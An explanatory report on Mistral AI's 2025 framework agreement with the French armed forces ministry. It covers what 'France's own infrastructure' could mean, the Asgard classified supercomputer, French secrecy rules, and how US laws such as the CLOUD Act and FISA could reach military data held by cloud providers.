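# French infrastructure and defence-data fine-tuning in Mistral AI's agreement with the French armed forces

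## The agreement and what Mistral said about it

On 8 January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces and Veterans announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The agreement lets the armed forces and several public research bodies with ties to the ministry use Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral promised in a LinkedIn post that its systems would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune its models on defence data. Neither party has published the contract, so some of what follows is inference.

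### Models, weights and framework agreements

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Choose a likely fragment, add it to the text, run the program again, and after a few hundred rounds there is a summary or a translation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are simply numbers, usually billions of them. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the fragments of a text. Training then means adjusting $\theta$ to make

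$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible over a huge body of text, or in other words making the fragments that really did come next as probable as possible. Inference is the use of the finished model: the weights stay fixed, a question goes in and an answer comes out. Fine-tuning resumes training from weights that already exist, on a smaller body of text that somebody has chosen for a purpose.

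The public model *Mistral-Military-24B* illustrates this, though it was made by a third party, racineai, and not by the ministry. Racineai took a Mistral base model with 24 billion weights, trained it further on about 4 billion word fragments of openly available military text, and merged the result with the version Mistral had trained to follow instructions. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, the model takes up roughly 48 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it without sending their questions to another machine.

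The usual alternative is to send each question over the internet to the provider's machines, so a promise about where a model runs has practical consequences. Mistral can easily make that promise because it already publishes the weights of many of its models. According to *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026), these now include Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model. The ministry could therefore have used some of Mistral's models without any agreement, wherever the licence allowed it. A contract can add unpublished models, software, support, and people to do the fine-tuning.

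A framework agreement (*accord-cadre*) sets the terms on which a public buyer may place later orders, without necessarily listing those orders. A notice for a different French defence contract in TED (2026), the EU's online journal of public tenders, illustrates the form. In that contract, the buyer commits at the outset to having a system developed, installed and commissioned. Later purchase orders cover yearly maintenance, fault diagnosis and the transfer of skills to administrators and users, and separate follow-on contracts cover any extensions. Whether Mistral's agreement includes a similar upfront commitment is not public. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) contrasts the agreement with a single-use contract and describes its advantage as flexibility, since the ministry can add tools over time. That flexibility also means that the agreement's existence does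 not show whether the ministry uses Mistral's products very heavily or hardly at all.

### From AMIAD to the agreement

The ministry, the buyer in the agreement, created its own AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), on 1 May 2024, according to a parliamentary hearing republished by Theatrum Belli (2025). AMIAD supervises and coordinates all of the ministry's AI projects and reports directly to the minister, according to the Ministère des Armées' January 2025 press kit, *L'IA enjeux de défense*. At that time, the ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI, some of them working systems and others only ideas.

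AASSDN, an association of former members of France's defence intelligence services, describes AMIAD as a digital arsenal that produces and integrates AI as well as prescribing it. This matters for the Mistral deal because a buyer with its own engineers can, at least in principle, install, test and adapt a model without handing the whole job to the supplier. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that the agency's hundredth engineer would arrive within days, ahead of schedule. The agency planned to have 300 staff by the end of 2026, with 250 at the technical centre in Bruz, near Rennes, and 50 in research at Palaiseau, south of Paris.

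AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 that three quarters of his agency's hiring was technical. He also said that the AI industry is unlike the prime contractors that normally supply the armed forces, and that AMIAD would have to learn to work with a different sort of company.

Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gives €130 million for the ministry's defence AI strategy in the 2024 budget. That sum is due to double by the end of the current military programming law, which sets defence spending over several years. The figure covers the whole strategy, so it does not show AMIAD's own budget or how much Mistral will earn.

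Mistral entered formally on 4 March 2025. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, was opening AMIAD's research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, and in his presence Rondepierre signed a protocol with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist. The two sides had been in contact for some time, it seems, since the January press kit already has a line about a recent "rapprochement" with the company. The press release, Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), sets out two strands:

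- joint research on multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation, and embedded models, which run on board a vehicle or device;
- the "industrialisation" of certain products for French defence, meaning the step from prototype to something the forces can use routinely.

The release gives no price. The €15 million that Lecornu announced the same day was for a defence institute building on the campus.

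The framework agreement followed nine months later. Army Recognition, drawing on the ministry's press release of 8 January 2026, dates the agreement's notification to 16 December 2025. A French public buyer notifies a contract by sending the signed copy to the winner, and the contract normally takes effect from then. Army Recognition also reports a three-year term, which would run to December 2028 if it began at notification, and says the value is undisclosed.

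Marchandon's Reuters report, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, says the agreement is open to the ministry's armed forces, directorates and services, and to affiliated public bodies. It names three of these public bodies: the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), whose work includes France's nuclear warheads; the aerospace research office ONERA; and SHOM, the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service. AMIAD oversees the arrangement. The agreement permits all of these bodies to place orders, and Army Recognition's headline that France "deploys" Mistral across the military considerably overstates this. Since then, the ministry has used Mistral's technology for tasks including drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, Thierry (2026) reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

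### Mistral's statement, claim by claim

Marchandon quotes one sentence of the LinkedIn post and paraphrases another. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) paraphrases more fully and closely follows the same wording. Together, the two accounts contain four claims.

Mistral said its solutions will be "deployed on France's own infrastructure". The phrase leaves unclear whether the ministry, another part of the state, or a French company with a data centre in France would host the military data. Commentators have read it in incompatible ways, and Mistral's wording does not settle which reading is right. TechRepublic takes it to mean that everything will run on France's own systems and nothing on foreign or commercial clouds. Army Recognition, describing what Mistral's products allow, includes private cloud, which is computing reserved for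 one customer that a commercial host can supply.

According to the same sentence, the choice of infrastructure also ensures "full control over critical data and technologies". This is a reasonable inference for data, at least in part, because questions and documents can stay on a machine the ministry controls if the model runs there. The inference is much weaker for technologies, since a buyer can own the computer and still lack the right to modify the model on it, or the means to replace that model when it becomes outdated.

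The ministry sets a stricter standard for sovereignty than Mistral's statement does. Its January 2025 press kit lists three components: managing data storage, mastering the models, and possessing the computing capacity. The infrastructure's location is relevant to the first and third, but mastering the models depends on licences, documentation and skilled people, which a data centre does not supply.

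In Marchandon's paraphrase, Mistral would fine-tune models on defence data to provide specific solutions for operational needs. DefenseMirror adds that the company will deploy the resulting applications "at scale". In both versions, Mistral does the fine-tuning. This is a little hard to reconcile with full French control of the data, because whoever fine-tunes a model normally handles the training text or at least writes the software that does. To reconcile the two, Mistral engineers with security clearances could work inside the ministry's premises, or AMIAD's engineers could run Mistral's tools themselves. Mistral did not say which it had in mind.

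According to DefenseMirror, the armed forces will also have access to Mistral's teams of scientists and engineers, a claim absent from the Reuters report. So the ministry is buying people's time as well as software, which makes the first of those two possibilities more plausible.

Some descriptions of the deal refer to "operational and administrative" needs, but Mistral's statement mentions only operational needs in both Marchandon's and DefenseMirror's versions. "Administrative" most likely comes from the way the ministry classifies its AI. The press kit lists three categories: embedded AI, inside weapons and vehicles; AI for operations, such as the analysis of satellite images; and *IA organique*, which the ministry ties to administration and which covers personnel, finance, infrastructure and health. Rondepierre explains the last category there by calling the ministry "a business like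 any other", whose staff need effective AI every day. AMIAD's mission covers both operational and administrative AI, so the phrase is a fair description of the agency's purpose, and quite possibly of the agreement's, but it adds to what Mistral promised.

### Who gives foreign reach as the reason

The parties have not specifically said that France chose Mistral to keep its military data away from American law, though that is a natural assumption.

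According to the ministry's press kit, AMIAD's task is to let France master these technologies "so as not to depend on other powers". Lecornu called for "a conquest of sovereignty", and the March 2025 release describes the partnership's aim as leadership and technological sovereignty for French defence. In an interview with the Ministère des Armées, Rondepierre equated sovereignty in AI with mastering the technologies. He was even less specific about the framework agreement itself, saying it would "consolidate our position and prepare the armed forces for future challenges". None of these statements names a country or a law.

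Mistral's does not either. The company offered full control in January 2026. In April, Mistral (2026) repeated the two parts of the old protocol on a customer page and said they would ensure France's "technological independence".

The legal argument comes from commentators. Army Recognition warns of relying on foreign models subject to "extraterritorial regulations such as U.S. cloud and data laws", and TechRepublic writes that France aims to reduce its exposure to "foreign jurisdictions". Neither attributes the point to an official. They may well be right about what French officials think, and a state that does not want to depend on other powers presumably does not want those powers reading its files either. But dependence and legal exposure need different remedies, because a ministry could protect its data perfectly and still be unable to build a successor to the model it relies on.

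Mistral also has a commercial reason to talk this way. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that the company, being weaker than the industry's leaders, has made sovereignty, local deployment and control of data its selling point. This is a reason to read "full control" as a supplier's phrase until a contract term supports it, though it does not make the January statement false.

The ministry has since used stronger language. On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to the press release *Intelligence artificielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2026). The ministry's stated reason was again readiness for war, in this case a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The phrase resembles one in the EU treaties, which let a member state set aside ordinary procurement rules to protect the essential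 interests of its security. The designation came six months after the ministry notified the agreement, so it is poor evidence of why the ministry signed.

### What the parties have not published

The January announcements leave out nearly everything an engineer or a lawyer would ask for first.

- Neither party named the machines. The ministry has a classified supercomputer, Asgard, which is an obvious candidate for secret work, but much of the ministry's daily business is not secret and could run elsewhere.
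- They did not name the models either, or say whether the ministry gets only the weights that anyone can download or also Mistral's unpublished ones.
- "Defence data" could cover anything from maintenance manuals to intelligence reports. The harm from a leak would differ enormously between the two, and so would the precautions worth paying for.
- The licence terms are unknown. They would show whether the ministry may keep, copy and modify the models after the three years are up, who owns a model once it has learned from French military data, and whether Mistral may reuse anything it learns in the process.
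- Neither announcement mentions limits on use. Army Recognition expects Mistral's tools to speed up staff work "rather than automating lethal action", but it says that its list of likely uses is an inference from the scope of the deal and from Mistral's products. The March 2025 protocol covers robotics and embedded models, and the ministry's own examples of embedded AI include missile seekers and anti-drone guns.

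## What "France's own infrastructure" can mean

Mistral promised that its systems would run on "France's own infrastructure", in the words that Marchandon quotes. A computer can be France's in more than one sense. It may stand in a French town and belong to an American company, or belong to a French ministry and depend on somebody else's technicians. Five properties matter here, and they can come apart:

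- Location: the country and site where the machine stands.
- Ownership: who bought it and may decide what happens to it.
- Operation: whose staff run it. They install updates, swap failed disks and hold the administrator passwords, so they can usually reach whatever is on the machine.
- Jurisdiction: the states whose laws bind the operator. A company can be answerable to more than one.
- Custody: who holds the model's weights, and who holds the encryption keys that make stored data readable.

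A customer with only an account does not have custody of the model and cannot move it to another machine. Encryption keys keep stored documents unreadable to outsiders, but a document must be in readable form while the model processes it. On ordinary hardware, an operator with enough access could copy the document at that moment, whoever holds the keys.

French public bodies already own and run computing infrastructure under different arrangements. The tax administration manages its own cloud, Nubo, which a hearing chairman called sovereign and proprietary in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026). The national computing agency GENCI acquired Jean Zay, one of the country's most powerful supercomputers, but an institute of the CNRS, France's main public research organisation, hosts and runs it, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. This split between owner and operator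 hardly matters for national control, since both bodies are French.

Who holds the model's weights matters more in the universities' case. *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), a presentation by Amue, the universities' shared-services agency, describes a trial in which universities use Mistral's chat assistant and the model Mistral Medium 3.1. They reach the model through an API, a channel for sending requests to someone else's program. The supplier is French, but the universities do not hold the model's weights.

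An American company's data centre near Paris is in France but only partly under French jurisdiction. A parliamentary committee reviewed this problem in May 2026, after nearly fifty hearings on the state's dependence on American suppliers. According to the Assemblée nationale record, the state had moved towards sovereign hosting for its data, but operators of vital importance, the bodies whose failure would endanger the country, still depended heavily on outside cloud providers.

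A prime ministerial circular of 5 February 2026, four weeks after Mistral's statement, contains the government's official definition of digital sovereignty. An official explained at an Assemblée nationale hearing that it means a nation's ability to act autonomously in strategic areas by mastering its dependencies on non-European actors. The definition covers infrastructure, software, services, hosting and hardware, so being located in France is not enough to meet it. But it is also looser than Mistral's phrase, because a cloud in Germany run by a German operator could meet it without being France's own infrastructure.

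### Five places to run a model

The table lists the main hosting options, from the least national control to the most.

| Option | Location | Ownership | Operation | Jurisdiction | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's public service | Mistral chooses | Mistral or a company it rents from | Mistral, perhaps with the host's staff | French, plus the law of any foreign host | Mistral |
| American cloud's data centre in France | France | American company | American company or its subsidiary | French and American | Customer can load its own weights; keys depend on the contract |
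| Certified French-run cloud | France | French company | French company | French and EU | Customer can load its own weights; keys depend on the contract |
| The ministry's own networks | Ministry sites | Ministry | Ministry, with cleared contractors | French | Ministry, if its licence includes the weights |
| Air-gapped machine | A guarded site | Ministry | Cleared staff | French | Ministry, if its licence includes the weights |

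The top two rows could arguably be swapped, because a customer of an American cloud can rent bare machines, install its own copy of a Mistral model and decide when to update it. Mistral's public service offers none of these options. However, the American cloud customer loses legal protection. The certificate in the third row is SecNumCloud, awarded by the French cybersecurity agency, and it includes protection against non-European law. Some French-run clouds depend on American software, which the ownership column does not show.

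The Commissariat au numérique de défense (CND) is now the main operator of the ministry's own networks. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Réorganisation du numérique au ministère, création du Commissariat au numérique de Défense*, the CND took over the bodies that had set the ministry's digital policy, run its networks and managed its digital projects. AMIAD was to join it in 2026. Rondepierre had welcomed the plan at a January 2025 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). At the time he had to handle hosting himself, and he wanted an operator to supply the supercomputer, the software and a modernised cloud so that his agency could concentrate on applications.

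The CND has since sought companies to build a cloud, called RAPId CLOUD, for the ministry's unclassified work. The tender notice, BOAMP's *Réalisation en mode agile des produits constituant l’infrastructure d’hébergement cloud non classifiée* (2026), gives an estimated value of €180 million and a ceiling of €335 million. About €110 million of the estimate is for platforms and cloud services, including training, and the other €70 million is for shared business services. The contracts last four years, with up to three renewals, and bidders need a security clearance even though the cloud will hold nothing classified.

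So the ministry wants its own machines for unclassified as well as classified work, but in June 2026 it was still choosing who would build them. Any Mistral model running on the ministry's unclassified systems in January must have used earlier infrastructure.

An air-gapped machine has no link to any outside network. Software, documents and weights arrive on inspected physical media, and results leave by an equally controlled route. A language model works fairly well in this setting because inference needs only the weights and the question. It is less convenient for the people who bring in updates and for users, who need a terminal inside the perimeter.

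### What the secrecy rules allow

The marking on a document limits which of these options the ministry can use for it. France has two levels of national defence secret, Secret and Très Secret ("top secret"), which replaced three older levels in 2021. The defence code distinguishes them by the consequences of disclosure, which are harm to defence and national security for Secret and exceptionally serious harm for Très Secret. Below these is Diffusion Restreinte ("restricted distribution"), a marking for sensitive information that is not legally a defence secret.

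Interministerial general instruction 1300 contains the detailed rules for classified information, and interministerial instruction 901 covers the computer systems that handle information marked Diffusion Restreinte. Both require accreditation (*homologation*), in which a responsible authority examines a system and formally accepts the risks that remain after its security measures.

An accredited system for Diffusion Restreinte data may connect to the internet through a protective gateway, and a private company may host it. A certified French-run cloud could therefore host such a system, but the system would still need its own accreditation. Mistral's ordinary public service is not suitable for this data.

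Information classified Secret requires a system accredited for that level, premises with matching physical protection, and users who have both a clearance and a need to know. A company can hold such information if the state has cleared the company as well as the users, but only on a dedicated classified system, not on a shared commercial cloud. Très Secret requires a higher clearance and stricter separation. In practice, information at these levels can be held only on the ministry's classified networks, air-gapped machines and the classified systems of cleared contractors. Documents with a separate marking, Spécial France, cannot be shared with any foreigners, including allies.

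These rules suit paper documents better than AI systems. Rondepierre told the deputies that the handling of defence secrets was still inspired by documents locked in safes. He needed to combine intelligence, tactical and logistics data held in separate silos under different classifications, and he admitted that this conflicted with the principles of security and system design. If one machine holds Secret intelligence beside restricted maintenance records, the whole machine has to meet the rules for Secret unless its designers can convincingly separate the two. A mechanic who only wants the maintenance records then needs a clearance.

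### Asgard

The ministry's best-known supercomputer project for classified work is Asgard, short for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*. Lecornu announced it at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024. *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (Ruitenberg, 2024) quotes him as saying it was "unthinkable to run AI on potentially classified material" on a network that was not completely secure. He also planned to let French defence firms run AI on Asgard and to give computing time to the higher education ministry and other departments, following the model of the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s.

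On 24 October 2024 the Ministère des Armées announced that it had awarded the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, together with Orange, the French telecoms company. The machine would stand at Mont-Valérien, a fortress in Suresnes, just west of Paris. It would have no internet connection, and French citizens with defence-secrecy clearance would maintain it. The ministry expected delivery in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year.

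Most of the five answers for Asgard are clear. It is on a French military site, and Rondepierre described it as a machine that "we are buying", which points to state ownership. It is a little less certain who operates it, because the maintenance condition covers the technicians' nationality and clearance, and the ministry did not say who employs them. A soldier would meet the condition, but so would a cleared French engineer employed by HPE's French subsidiary. France also depends on the American manufacturer, though in a different way than it would on an American operator.

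The ministry opened Asgard on 4 September 2025, slightly ahead of the delivery date it had given. The opening date comes from press coverage collected in OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer*, where an automatically generated summary names the ministry and AMIAD as operators. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), the machine was in use by June 2026 and could be used to train AI models on the ministry's classified data.

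The ministry's announcements describe Asgard as the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. Lecornu declined to give its capacity in 2024, and the contract announcement doesn't include its speed or number of processors. Outsiders can't check a ranking of classified machines whose owners don't publish their performance. Performance figures for publicly funded civilian machines are public. The CNRS gives 125.9 million billion operations per second for Jean Zay, and Ruitenberg gave 380 million billion for Finland's LUMI, then Europe's fastest supercomputer.

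Rondepierre told the deputies that he would need the whole of "the current computer" to retrain a large language model for defence in a more or less reasonable time. He was speaking in January 2025, before the delivery of Asgard, so he may have meant an older machine, although a moment later he discussed the one on order and said it would be obsolete in a few years. If he meant Asgard, building a large model from scratch would leave no computing capacity for other users, and adapting an existing model would be a much more sensible use of the machine.

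Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* describes the design as a dense cluster of AI processors with very fast links between them, and storage that can replay large volumes of radar, video and underwater sound. Security measures include physical compartments, strict identity checks, separation between groups of processors, and logs for auditors. The article gives no quantities, and almost any large AI cluster in a secure building would fit the description, so it is better evidence of what such a machine needs than of what this one contains. Speaking of the processors in general, Rondepierre said that Nvidia, the American chip company, had a near-monopoly and that the ministry was obliged to buy from it through its partners.

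Army Recognition also reports that Asgard is on an air-gapped classified network, which can connect more than one computer. AMIAD's engineers at Bruz are roughly 300 kilometres away, so either they travel to Mont-Valérien or a classified network links the two sites without using the internet. The ministry's phrase, "not connected to the internet", is consistent with either.

Asgard's role in training is better documented than its role in inference. The ministry bought the computing capacity to "train and specialise" models, and its June 2026 note mentions only training. Army Recognition writes that the machine is also meant to run models, and Lecornu's 2024 remarks suggest the same. Training can occupy thousands of processors for weeks and then stop, while inference handles small requests throughout the day and works best near its users. AMIAD could also train a model on Asgard and copy it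 to a server on a ship, so proof that Mistral's models had been fine-tuned at Mont-Valérien would not show where soldiers use them.

### Where Mistral's models could be running

Neither the ministry nor Mistral has publicly said that the company's models run on Asgard or any other named system, and press accounts of the agreement don't say so either. Mistral's customer page names no host, and the ministry's June note on Asgard does not mention Mistral. Army Recognition illustrates its article on the deal with a photograph of Asgard, which makes the connection look firmer than it is.

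The circumstantial case for Asgard is still reasonable. The ministry notified the agreement in December 2025, just when Asgard was due to become fully operational. Rondepierre had also explained that AMIAD does some projects jointly with its partners because the ministry's data is confidential and cannot circulate freely, which implies that a partner's model has to be brought to the data. He also said that his agency audits outside tools for security and alignment (whether they behave as intended) to know exactly what is inside them, which is much easier if it has the model's weights.

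Asgard is unlikely to be the only host, though. Thierry lists both the drafting of arms contracts and Pendragon, an experimental robotic combat unit. People who draft contracts need a tool on their office network, and a robot in the field may not always have a link to Mont-Valérien. The ministry also planned to open its own chatbot, Génial, to all staff by the end of 2024, before Asgard existed, so it must have intended to run a language model elsewhere. Its 15 data and AI centres, which it placed close to operational units, are also possible hosts. Mistral's promise therefore most likely refers to several ministry systems at different protection levels.

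"France" could also refer to more than the ministry. The Atomic Energy Commission may place orders under the agreement, and its military division has a supercomputer, EXA1. According to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*, EXA1 serves the division's simulation programme and its AI needs. A Mistral model on EXA1 would be on French infrastructure by any ordinary standard, even if it did not use the ministry's networks.

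An American company's data centre near Paris fits Mistral's words only if "France's own" refers to location alone, which is very hard to reconcile with the promise of "full control" in the same sentence. A French company's cloud is harder to rule out, because the exclusion of commercial clouds is TechRepublic's interpretation and isn't in Mistral's quoted words. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) mentions on-premises and private deployments, but its wording is so close to Army Recognition's that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

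The ministry's later policy leaves some room for a commercial host. According to the Ministère des Armées release *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the ministry must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependencies it accepts. But the release defines defence AI as AI within systems that allow the use or suppression of force. An assistant that drafts routine letters falls outside that definition, so the ministry could host it on a French company's cloud without contradicting this policy. Still, the ministry would have little reason to build its own unclassified cloud if it were content to rent one.

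## How a foreign provider or government could read military data

The usual case against storing French military data with an American cloud company, even in a data centre outside Paris, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. American law binds the company.
2. That law covers any data the company controls, wherever the data is stored.
3. The company can technically read the data.
4. A contract with the customer does not release the company from the law.
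5. Therefore, storing the data in France does not prevent its disclosure to the US government.

The argument is valid, and American cloud companies do not seriously dispute that American law binds them. Most of the disagreement is about whether the company can read the data, which depends on how engineers build the system and not on where it is located.

### Warrants for criminal evidence

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, covers electronic evidence held by service providers. The Supreme Court was then considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and the Act ended the case by making the server's location irrelevant. The Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose whatever is in its "possession, custody or control", a test that Richard (2025) explains for the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*.

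A company possesses a file that is on its own disks and has custody of a file it keeps for a customer. Control is broader, and American courts generally decide it by asking whether the company has the legal right to obtain the file, though some ask only whether it could obtain the file in practice. A parent company in Seattle therefore controls a file if it can tell its French subsidiary to copy it. Richard therefore counts data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and by non-American companies with American customers, as within reach of American law.

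To get the content of a customer's files, investigators need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. Investigators therefore cannot search a foreign ministry's archive just to see what is there, but they might be able to search it in a corruption case about arms sales. Airbus settled bribery cases with French, British and American prosecutors in 2020, and the French ministry now drafts arms contracts with Mistral's technology. If an American company hosted those drafts, investigators in a similar case could obtain them.

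A provider can ask the court to modify or cancel some orders if compliance could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). Such a government has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. For data from other countries, the provider can still invoke comity, the courts' general practice of respecting foreign law, but the judge may decide that the American interest is stronger.

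### Orders for intelligence

Intelligence agencies do not need evidence of a crime to target someone. From 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies target foreigners outside the United States, who could include French generals, to gather foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and handling the results, and a special court, most of whose work is secret, approved them for up to a year. The government could then direct communications companies to assist without a separate court order for each target.

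Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continues under orders and directives already in force. These run until 17 March 2027 at the latest, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some members of Congress want to revive the programme through the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Their opponents want to add a warrant requirement. The version the Congressional Research Service describes would apply to searches of the collected data for information about Americans, so it would give a French ministry little protection.

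Permanently ending Section 702 would protect French citizens more than the French armed forces. US agencies would then generally need an individual order under Title I of FISA, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is hard to show for most French citizens, but the French state is a foreign power by definition. The president can also authorise some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, such as surveillance of communications channels that only foreign powers use.

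Executive Order 12333 separately authorises US agencies to collect intelligence abroad, including in bulk. They can do this without a provider's help, by intercepting signals or breaking into computers. Using a French host offers no legal protection against such collection, so the ministry has to rely on the technical security of its systems.

| Route | Purpose | Who approves it | Provider's role | Status in December 2026 |
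|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act warrant | Evidence of a crime | A judge, case by case | Hands over data it controls | In force |
| FISA Section 702 | Foreign intelligence | A special court, for a whole programme | Assists when directed | Expired, but existing directives continue |
| FISA Title I | Foreign intelligence | The same court, usually target by target | Assists when ordered | In force |
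| Executive Order 12333 | Foreign intelligence gathered abroad | The executive branch | None needed | In force |

### What the companies said under oath

Microsoft France gave the best-known evidence on this subject to a Senate inquiry into public procurement, at a hearing scheduled for 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that public-sector data would never go to American authorities without French authorisation. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question was about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies. In PPC Land's translation, Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it." ActuIA also quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

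Carniaux added that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that its published figures showed no European company affected in recent years. His colleague Pierre Lagarde said that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data would not leave the EU, even during processing. The two answers are consistent, because the CLOUD Act applies to data a provider controls, wherever that data is held.

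Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced similar questions, again under oath, at a hearing on 13 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. She knew of one disclosure in three years involving private companies. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States.

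The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what would happen once every appeal had failed. De Bilbao again cited Microsoft's record and its promise to contest requests, and offered a fuller answer in writing. AWS's representative said the situation had never arisen. Google's said that his company obeys judges, whether they are French, German or American. Microsoft and AWS did not say yes or no, which Chatelain took to mean that they would comply too. That seems right, since neither claimed a right to defy a final order.

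The companies' record is fairly reassuring about criminal cases but is much weaker evidence about intelligence. Google's representative said that American rules let the company publish FISA figures only in broad bands, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff know nothing more precise. AWS said its count included secret requests. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that a company could publish exact totals when some orders are secret. He is not neutral, having sued unsuccessfully to overturn the agreement that allows transfers of personal data to certified American companies. But his doubt is reasonable, because an executive in Paris can truthfully swear to know of no secret order if nobody in the United States was allowed to mention it.

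A contract can still help by obliging the provider to contest orders for data. De Bilbao said Microsoft had contested a FISA order in an American federal court and won. European law gives a provider stronger grounds for refusal than a contract does. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take all measures to keep non-personal data from foreign authorities, as Richard explains. An American company operating in France could therefore face conflicting legal duties, and neither European law guarantees which it would follow.

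### One question on two systems

Suppose an officer asks a language model to summarise a ten-page report on faults in a frigate's sonar. On a cloud service run by an American company, the report would typically pass through these steps:

1. The officer's laptop encrypts the report and sends it over the network. Somebody tapping the cable would get only scrambled text.
2. A server at the provider decrypts the report, checks the officer's account and passes the text on.
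3. Software divides the text into fragments, converts them to numbers, and loads these into the memory of an AI processor that already holds the model's weights.
4. The model computes the summary, keeping intermediate results about the whole report in memory.
5. The server encrypts the summary and sends it back. It may also save the question and answer in a chat history, an error log or a backup, usually in encrypted form.

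The report is readable from the second step until the summary leaves the machines the provider runs. Encrypting the disks protects only the saved copies.

The reason is mathematical. Write $x$ for the report, $E_k$ for encryption with a key $k$, and $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$. The disk holds $c = E_k(x)$, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. The model learned from readable text, so $f_\theta(c)$ is useless. The machine has to compute

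$$f_\theta(D_k(c)) = f_\theta(x),$$

where $D_k$ is decryption, and by then it has the whole report in readable form. A technique called homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it needs so much extra computing that it has not become an ordinary way to run large models.

On the ministry's own server, the report goes through the same steps and is just as readable in memory, but the people who can copy it are the ministry's administrators and cleared contractors. No American cloud company has a copy to hand over. Mistral doesn't either, unless the ministry sends it error logs or lets its engineers connect remotely. A disloyal administrator or a foreign hacker could still steal the report, and the ministry would have to detect the theft on its own.

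Keeping the data secret depends more on who operates the machine than on who made the model, so a French supplier is not strictly necessary. Google's representative told the deputies that his company sells fully disconnected systems with AI, and that they do well in defence. Microsoft also offers disconnected systems. If the ministry ran an American model on an isolated machine and sent nothing back, the model's developer would not have the sonar report to hand over if ordered to.

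### Customer-held keys and confidential computing

A customer who has to use another company's machines can keep the encryption keys in its own vault or with a third company. AWS named the French companies Devoteam and Thales as possible holders. The cloud service must then request access from the vault each time it needs to open a file, and the vault can deny the request. In the weakest arrangement, the provider stores the keys in its own key service, and an order could cover the keys along with the data. Keeping the keys away from the provider protects stored files that nobody is using. It doesn't protect the sonar report during step three above, because the vault has already granted access by then.

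Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts its working memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. The chip also computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer's vault checks the fingerprint and signature, and releases the decryption key only if the software is exactly what the customer approved. For this to work with a language model, the AI processor must have the same protection as the main processor, and the officer's encrypted connection must end inside the protected area rather than at the provider's gateway.

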